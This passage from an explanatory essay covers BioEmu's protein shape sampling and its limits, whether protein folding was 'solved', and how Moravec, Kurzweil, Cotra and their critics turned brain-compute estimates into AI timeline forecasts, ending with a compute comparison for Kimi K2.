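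The team trained BioEmu first on structures from the AlphaFold database, then on more than 200 milliseconds of simulations of thousands of proteins, and finally on more than 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability. In the last stage, the network generated rough shapes for a sequence, and the team adjusted the network until the share of folded shapes agreed with the measurement.

To measure the speed-up, the team compared BioEmu with the simulations of twelve fast-folding proteins on Anton. Repeating those simulations on a Titan V graphics card would take from 2,000 hours for the smallest protein to more than 100,000 for one of the others. Generating 10,000 shapes with BioEmu on the same card took from less than a minute to about an hour, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. The team also trained separate versions of BioEmu, each on eleven of the proteins, and tested each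 version on the one left out. The average error in the relative stability of different shapes was 0.74 kilocalories per mole, about the same as the difference between two ordinary force fields.

BioEmu's speed-up doesn't count the 200 milliseconds of simulation used to train it. One RTX 4090 simulates a small protein at 1.64 microseconds a day, so it would need more than 300 years to simulate that much. If the simulated systems had about 32,000 atoms each, calculating the pair forces alone would take around 4 × 10^22 FLOP, several times the computing used to train AlphaFold. BioEmu saves computing because researchers can run the training simulations once and then use the trained model for many other proteins.

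For stability, the average error was just under 0.9 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, stability is related to the balance between the folded and unfolded forms by

folded ÷ unfolded = e^(stability ÷ 0.6)

so an error of 0.9 changes the ratio by a factor of about 4.5. A protein with a true stability of 2 is folded 97% of the time, while a prediction that is off by 0.9 would give 86% or 99%. That is good enough to tell a stable protein from an unstable one, but less useful for choosing between similar candidates. The correlation with the measurements was about 0.6.

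Another limitation is that BioEmu can show that a very stable protein is stable, but not how stable. A protein with a folding stability of 8 kilocalories per mole is unfolded in about one of every 700,000 samples, so a set of 10,000 will usually contain no unfolded shapes.

Tests by other researchers have had mixed results. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*, found that BioEmu reproduced which parts of a protein are flexible and which move together. However, it missed a mutation's effect on the balance of shapes, and it sometimes favoured less stable shapes over more stable ones. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) warns that if the initial structure is wrong, as it was for a protein called pro-IL-18, the whole range of shapes can be wrong too.

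The first BioEmu handled only single protein chains at one temperature, with no drugs or membranes. Its samples could contain folded and unfolded shapes in the right proportions, but they didn't show how long the protein takes to go from one to the other. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to complexes of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. Its errors in relative stability were between 0.7 and 1.2 kilocalories per mole, but for proteins and protein complexes it found only about half of the states that appeared in simulations. The older version was still more accurate for single proteins, probably because the new one hasn't yet had the final stage of training on measured stabilities.

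BioEmu2 can also predict how a structure will change over time. Given a structure and a time interval, it generates a structure that the molecule might have reached by the end. A jump of one microsecond replaces 500 million steps of two femtoseconds, and takes no more computing than a jump of one nanosecond. The team used it on PUMA, a protein segment that is loose by itself and folds into a helix when it attaches to another protein. They generated 500 sequences of jumps, each covering 6.5 milliseconds. In 78% of them, PUMA attached in the right place, usually after forming a helix in the wrong position.

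This is much closer to a folding simulation than a single predicted structure is. But nearly all the training data on motion came from simulations of up to one microsecond, so a process lasting milliseconds is far outside the range of that data. Gastegger and colleagues say the model's rates and routes for slow processes such as folding are hypotheses to test, not reliable measurements.

### Whether folding was "solved"

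After the 2020 contest, the CASP organisers declared structure prediction solved for single protein chains. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi agreed in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of a protein that a prediction gets right. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. AlQuraishi had not expected that level for most proteins until the late 2020s, and had thought it might even be impossible without physical simulation.

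AlQuraishi also pointed out that people use "protein folding" for several problems, including predicting the shape of one chain, of a complex, or of each major form a protein can take. He thought nearly all of them had become engineering problems, meaning that specialists knew what to do, even if it would take a lot of work. He made an exception for the process by which a chain folds, which he called "a completely different problem" that might take from five to 100 years to solve. Later work mostly supports him. Predictors now handle complexes and can work from a single sequence, but they still fail on many antibodies, and nobody has a learned model that gives reliable folding rates.

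People who object to the word "solved" have a strong case if they mean the original scientific question. A predicted structure doesn't show how fast a chain folds or by what route, and it doesn't explain how a chain misfolds and sticks to other chains, as happens in Alzheimer's disease. The network can also predict the right shape without anyone learning which forces mattered most.

They can also object that the method depends on the experiments it was supposed to replace. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, describes AlphaFold as built on decades of laboratory structures. Uneven coverage in the archive may also bias the models. In 86% of test cases, for example, BioEmu found the shape a protein takes with a small molecule attached, but it found the shape without one in only 56%. Lewis and colleagues suspect this is because the archive often has many structures of a protein with something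 attached and only one or two without.

Most users, though, wanted a protein's structure and could use it without knowing how the protein folds. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58%. Biologists use such structures to interpret X-ray and microscope data, and drug designers use them to find molecules that attach to a target. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design small proteins for five targets in cancer and immunology, and 36 to 88% of the designs attached in laboratory tests.

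So the cost of finding a structure has fallen enormously, mainly because an easier task replaced the original one:

| Task | FLOP | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating 100 microseconds of folding, as IBM estimated in 2001 | 10^23 | Route, folding time and final shape |
| The same simulation with current methods | 2 × 10^19 | The same |
| Rosetta, 120,000 candidates | Up to 10^18 | One shape |
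| AlphaFold 2, 384 amino acids | 2 × 10^15 | One shape |
| ESMFold2, 1,024 amino acids | 5 × 10^15 | One shape |
| BioEmu, 10,000 samples | Up to about 10^17 | A range of shapes and their proportions |

The simulations in the table give the right answers only if the protein folds within 100 microseconds and the force field is accurate. For a slower protein, the length of the chain gives a rough estimate of its folding time with almost no computing, but finding the steps by which the chain folds still takes simulation.

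## How Kurzweil and others turned compute estimates into dates

When Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing needs, a computer that fast was far beyond most budgets, so they asked how long people would have to wait for an affordable one. They reasoned from the steady fall in the price of computing:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(required ÷ available)

Here "available" is the computing that a fixed sum of money buys today, the doubling time is how long that amount takes to double, and log2 gives the number of doublings still needed. Moravec, for example, put the speed of AI programs in 1998 at about 500 million instructions per second. His figure for the brain, 10^14 instructions per second, is 200,000 times as fast, which takes 17.6 doublings to reach. At 18 months each, those doublings take about 26 years, which gives a date of 2024. Moravec expected cheap machines of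 this speed in the 2020s.

### Why the dates agreed better than the brain figures

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computing the brain is thought to need, so even a large error in that estimate moves the date by a modest number of years. If the brain needs a thousand times as much computing as a forecaster thought, the date moves back by about ten times the time computing power takes to double, since 2^10 is 1,024.

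| Brain figure too low by | Extra doublings | Delay at 1 year per doubling | At 16 months | At 2 years | At 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 years | 13 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| 1 million times | 20 | 20 years | 27 years | 40 years | 50 years |
| 1 billion times | 30 | 30 years | 40 years | 60 years | 75 years |

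Moravec's estimate of 10^14 and Kurzweil's of 2 × 10^16 differ by a factor of 200, which is less than eight doublings of computing power. Both men could therefore expect a $1,000 machine to match the brain at around the same time, so their agreement on the date is almost no evidence of which estimate was right.

An error in the doubling time shifts the predicted date more, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that personal computers provided more than 10^9 calculations per second and that the brain needed 10^16, a gap of about 23 doublings. Personal computers would close that gap in 2028 if their speed doubled every year, in 2051 if it doubled every two years, and in 2063 if it doubled every two and a half.

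Even a reliable long-term trend can stall for a decade. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's latest book, describes a simulation of the Earth's moving continents that the reviewer planned as a graduate student in about 1980. It would have taken at least ten years on the best computers of the time, so he proposed waiting ten years for a machine 100 times as fast. But Kurzweil's own chart shows no growth from 1978 to 1988, and it took another five or six years to catch up with the long-term trend.

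The forecaster also has to choose a price for the computer. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do the work of one person. In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked him whether AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any researcher. Hanson pointed out that if it depended on the typical computer, one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies later did something similar, spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on computing to train a single model. A forecast that assumes a fixed price doesn't account for this growth in spending.

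### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that computing would get cheaper at an ever faster rate. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The points curved upwards on a chart where a constant doubling time would give a straight line. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001. Moravec had seen much the same pattern, with doubling times of two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

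Kurzweil's explanation starts from the fact that engineers use computers to design better computers. If V is computing power per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, then

V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

where c1 and c2 are constants. The more powerful the computers, the faster knowledge grows, and more knowledge makes the computers more powerful. These two equations give ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes. To make it shrink, Kurzweil added spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially:

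dW/dt = c2 × N × V

The growth rate now rises in proportion to spending, so when spending doubles, the doubling time halves.

He then fitted a curve to his data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

The curve's doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. The curve reaches 10^16 in about 2023, the date given in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. The shrinking doubling time explains why Kurzweil worried so little about his brain figure. He calculated that a thousandfold error would delay the date by about eight years and a billionfold error by about 21, shorter delays than even those in the one-year column of the table above.

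Kurzweil's equations don't fit his curve well. The curve's growth rate rose 3.4-fold during the twentieth century, so the equations imply that spending on computing also rose only 3.4-fold. Spending actually grew from the cost of a few punched-card machines to what he estimated was about a trillion dollars a year. The mismatch probably arises because the equations leave out the fact that each improvement takes more research than the last. The data did show an acceleration up to 2001, but the equations were a poor reason to expect it to continue.

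Kurzweil agreed that Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, would soon end, and gave 2019 as the latest date. But he expected another technology to take over, as had happened each time an earlier one slowed down. Computing had already passed through five, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and he thought the sixth would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack memory chips on top of one another, but most computing still happens on flat silicon, and no sixth technology has replaced it.

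### What $1,000 buys now

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the trend as a "roughly straight line" rather than the upward curve he had drawn earlier, and gives a doubling time of about 16 months. He reports that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which matches one doubling every 16 months up to 2023. The curve in his 2005 book implied an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period.

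Even the 16-month doubling time depends on what counts as a calculation. In 2017 Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card cost $699 and did 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. In 2025 its RTX 5080 had a list price of $999, though many shops charged more, and did 5.6 × 10^13. Speed per dollar therefore grew by a factor of only 3.5 in almost eight years, doubling about every four years, before allowing for inflation. But the newer card also has circuits for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, and does about 9 × 10^14 operations a second with them. Comparing that with the older card's 32-bit speed gives a doubling time of 16 months.

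Low-precision arithmetic is good enough for running many neural networks, so it is reasonable to count it when estimating what a machine can do, but it is less suitable for simulating a neuron's voltage. Epoch AI compared 470 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 at a constant 32-bit precision and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years.

Kurzweil's figures for 2000 onwards assumed that special circuits would make the calculations in neural networks at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Such circuits now exist, but on the RTX 5080 they are only 16 times as fast as the ordinary circuits, even with 4-bit numbers. His curve gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for 2025, more than 50 times what the card can do.

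### How the forecasts fared

The outcomes below are in FLOP/s, with 64-bit arithmetic for supercomputers.

| Forecast | Brain figure | Machine | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | Late 1990s | 1996 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | A $699 card by 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 2018 at 16 bits; 5.6 × 10^13 at 32 bits in 2025 |
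| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | Supercomputer | 2004–2008 for the low figure, 2015–2024 for the high one | 2005 and 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | Supercomputer | 2010 | 2012 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 9 × 10^14 at 4 bits in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020 to 2025 | The same |
| Kurzweil, 2012 | 10^14 | Personal computer | Well before 2020 | 2018 at 16 bits, on a graphics card costing about $1,000 |
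| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 | Supercomputer | 2019 | 2022 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 | $1 million | 2042 | About 6 × 10^16 at 32 bits in 2025 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts held up well. He recalls thinking in the late 1970s that a supercomputer could reach 10^12 operations a second in about 20 years if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories did. ASCI Red, at the Sandia weapons laboratory, was the first to pass 10^12 FLOP/s, in December 1996. It wasn't built for AI, and by then Moravec had given up hope of an AI supercomputer. His 1988 forecast for cheap machines was too cautious by several years, and his 1998 forecast was about right.

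Bostrom's hardware forecast was just as good. In 1998 he argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. He expected the fastest computers to reach his low estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and his high estimate between 2015 and 2024, and they reached both within those periods. This shows that he extended the trend in supercomputers well, but not that either estimate of the brain was right.

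Kurzweil's supercomputer dates were close, but his $1,000 machine is far behind schedule by the brain figures he used at the time. His 2005 book dated that machine to 2025 from the chart of general-purpose computers, 2023 from the formula, and 2020 if people also used special chips and the idle time of other computers on the internet. He later lowered the requirement to about 10^14 cps on the website for his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, the 2024 book also uses 10^14.

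This hundredfold cut almost exactly cancels the shortfall in hardware. In a 2024 Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil gave the latest value on his chart as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. That is 1/74 of the computing needed for the brain he described in 2005 and slightly more than enough for the one he described in 2012. The forecast would have failed without the change, but Kurzweil didn't make it to rescue a failed forecast, since he made it 11 years before the 2023 date and 10^14 was already among his estimates in 2005.

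In the same interview, he said he had "figured we needed about a trillion" calculations per second to match a person, which is a further 100 times lower. He may have meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar, which his trend reaches in about 2027.

The Sandberg and Bostrom dates that AI Impacts lists are for a network of simple spiking neurons. The gaps between these and their dates for more detailed models imply that supercomputers double in speed about every year and ordinary hardware about every two years. Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard test in 2022, three years later than they expected. Progress has been slower since then. When El Capitan took the record in 2024, it was only about 60% faster than Frontier had been in 2022.

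The million-dollar machine may arrive earlier than predicted. Ignoring the price of the computers that hold them, $1 million would buy about a thousand RTX 5080s, which together would do 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2035. However, multiplying the roadmap's inputs for this level gives 10^19 FLOP/s, which $1 million would not buy until about 2044.

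Forecasts about technology in daily life are harder to score. Kurzweil judged 86% of the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book to be correct or essentially correct. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, asked volunteers to assess 105 of the same book's predictions for 2019, and they rated about a quarter as true or weakly true. Many of those predictions depended on what people would want to buy, which can't be predicted from trends in computing speed.

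### From a fast computer to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in 2001, and in 2005 he allowed about a decade after the $1,000 machine for developing the software. That put human-level AI at 2029, the year in which he has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges can't tell it from a person. He kept the date when he changed his compute estimate for the brain and when the doubling time stopped shrinking.

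His other well-known date, 2045, is for the Singularity, when he expects people to have merged with machines and become so much more intelligent that nobody today can imagine the result. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning, which combines the price of computing with the amount people spend on it. In the mid-2040s, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps and annual spending to be about $10^12:

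(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^26 = 10^35 cps of new computing each year

Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each total 10^26, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all humanity.

At a constant 16 months per doubling, going from 1.35 × 10^14 to 10^26 cps takes 39 doublings, which puts the date much later, at about 2076. The lower brain figure reduces the target to 10^24 cps, which would be reached in about 2067. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes a smaller change by 2045, in which people extend their minds "many millions-fold". A million brains at 10^14 cps each need 10^20 cps, which $1,000 would buy in about 2049. So 2045 is roughly consistent with his present trend, but only for a much weaker Singularity than the one he first forecast.

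*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law of accelerating returns as Kurzweil's proof that the Singularity is inevitable. A trend can't prove inevitability, especially when Kurzweil has had to adjust the curve to make it straighter.

### The objection that hardware is not software

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that software was the real obstacle. They thought human-level AI would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. Each advance in understanding a complex system, they argued, tends to make the next one harder, a problem they called the "complexity brake" and one that faster chips would not solve.

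Kurzweil replied that software improves exponentially too. His best example is a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000. This is good evidence that programmers can make a program far more efficient when they already know how to solve the problem, but nobody in 2011 knew how to write a program that could think like a person.

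The biologist PZ Myers attacked another part of the argument in 2010. Kurzweil had reasoned that the human genome contains about 50 million bytes of information after compression, and that if half of that describes the brain, the brain's design is no more complicated than about a million lines of code. Myers objected that the genome specifies proteins, not the brain itself. The proteins have to fold and interact in growing cells, and the brain develops from billions of these interactions. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome and had used it only to show that the amount of design information was limited. That limit doesn't show how long it will take to understand the brain, because even a short description can take an enormous amount of work to understand.

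Engineers have made progress by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, and the networks have learned to do things that nobody knew how to program. Kurzweil had expected engineers to scan the brain in great detail and then copy its methods, which has not happened. In his 2024 book, he argues that researchers neglected neural networks for decades mainly because they lacked the computing power, which became about 2.8 billion times cheaper between 1969 and 2016.

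He is largely right about this, and Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that AI would have to wait for a theory of the mind. But they were right that faster hardware doesn't automatically bring the software with it. In 2008 a supercomputer reached 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, and nobody could have made it hold a sensible conversation. Researchers still had to find networks that trained well at a large scale and collect the data to train them.

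### Training takes far more computing than running

Kurzweil and Moravec predicted when a machine would be able to run a mind, but neither estimated the computing needed to train one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast based on training. She used several comparisons with biology, or "anchors", to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy.

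One anchor is the computing a person's brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, about 32 years of life come to

10^15 × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Another is evolution, which had to produce the brain before anyone could be born with one. Cotra supposed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system that did about 10^4 FLOP/s, for roughly a billion years:

10^21 × 10^4 × 3 × 10^16 seconds ≈ 10^41 FLOP, to the nearest order of magnitude or so

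Several other anchors, mostly based on how much data neural networks of different sizes need, fall between these two. She gave those most of the weight.

The highest and lowest estimates are 17 orders of magnitude apart, or 56 doublings. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, they would give dates 141 years apart. The choice of estimate mattered little for Moravec and Kurzweil because the date depends on the logarithm of the compute required. It does matter with a range this wide and a doubling time this long.

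Cotra narrowed the dates by including two other trends. If algorithms also become twice as efficient every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, the rates add:

1 ÷ 2.5 + 1 ÷ 2.5 + 1 ÷ 2 = 1.3 doublings a year

That gives a combined doubling time of about nine months, though spending can't keep doubling for long once it reaches a noticeable share of the economy. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040.

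Other forecasts have also moved to earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the central estimates for human-level AI from models based on computing trends now fall in the 2030s. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, but the median for the automation of all jobs was 2116. Sarma and colleagues consider computing trends a useful guide, but they warn that the field has no settled forecasts of this type to check its methods against. The hardware forecasts above are easier to judge because anyone can look up a chip's speed and price.

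### The objection that the brain doesn't set the requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the amount of computing the brain does doesn't show how much a different design would need. He pointed out that the brain also uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the better researchers understand what they are doing, the less computing they will need.

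Protein structure prediction supports his argument. IBM counted the forces in a folding protein and estimated that simulating the process would take 10^23 operations. AlphaFold predicts the folded shape with about 10^15. Nobody could have worked out the lower figure by studying how real proteins fold.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's anchors were still useful as a loose upper limit, because a deliberate search should probably not need much more computing than evolution used to find a mind. This is a fair defence, and it resembles Carlsmith's view that his brain figure is enough computing but not the minimum. Karnofsky also concedes much of Yudkowsky's point, because an upper limit can't show that AI is still decades away.

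Dettmers had drawn that conclusion from biology in 2015, and he also thought Kurzweil's growth rate was out of date. His estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, compared with Kurzweil's 10^16, adds nearly 17 doublings, or more than 40 years if each doubling takes two and a half years. AI improved enormously over the following decade without needing a computer that fast.

### A current model compared with 10^15 FLOP/s

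The companies with the most capable AI models don't publish their sizes, but some others do. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each fragment of a word it produces. With one multiplication and one addition for each,

32 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per fragment

At 50 fragments a second, much faster than anyone speaks, the model needs 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a three-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. If it works through 10,000 fragments before answering a hard question, the answer takes 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP, less than the brain would do in one second at that rate. The calculation leaves out the comparisons the model makes with earlier text, which add a lot for long documents.

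An RTX 5080 could do this much arithmetic but couldn't hold the model. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up about 500 gigabytes, and the card has 16. As with the large brain simulations, memory is a tighter limit than speed. Neither Moravec's forecast nor Kurzweil's for a $1,000 machine allowed for such a large gap between memory and speed.

By 2026 the best AI models could write substantial programs and prove new mathematical theorems. If they use about as much computing as Kimi K2, or even 100 times more, then Moravec and Kurzweil were right that a machine running at well under 10^15 FLOP/s can do a great deal of intellectual work. That is strong evidence against Dettmers's claim that such abilities required far more computing. The comparison doesn't confirm 10^14 as the figure for the brain itself, because nobody knows what share of the brain those abilities use, and it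 has no bearing on brain emulation.

Yudkowsky can point out that the running cost came out far below most brain figures. But the same models also owe a great deal to the growth in computing that Kurzweil emphasised, because training takes so much more than running. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion fragments of text, each at about three times the arithmetic of running the model:

6.4 × 10^10 × 3 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

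The training compute is three times Cotra's starting figure for a human childhood and early adulthood, and a tiny fraction of her figure for evolution. The training would have taken about 700 years at the 1.35 × 10^14 FLOP/s that Kurzweil's $1,000 buys.
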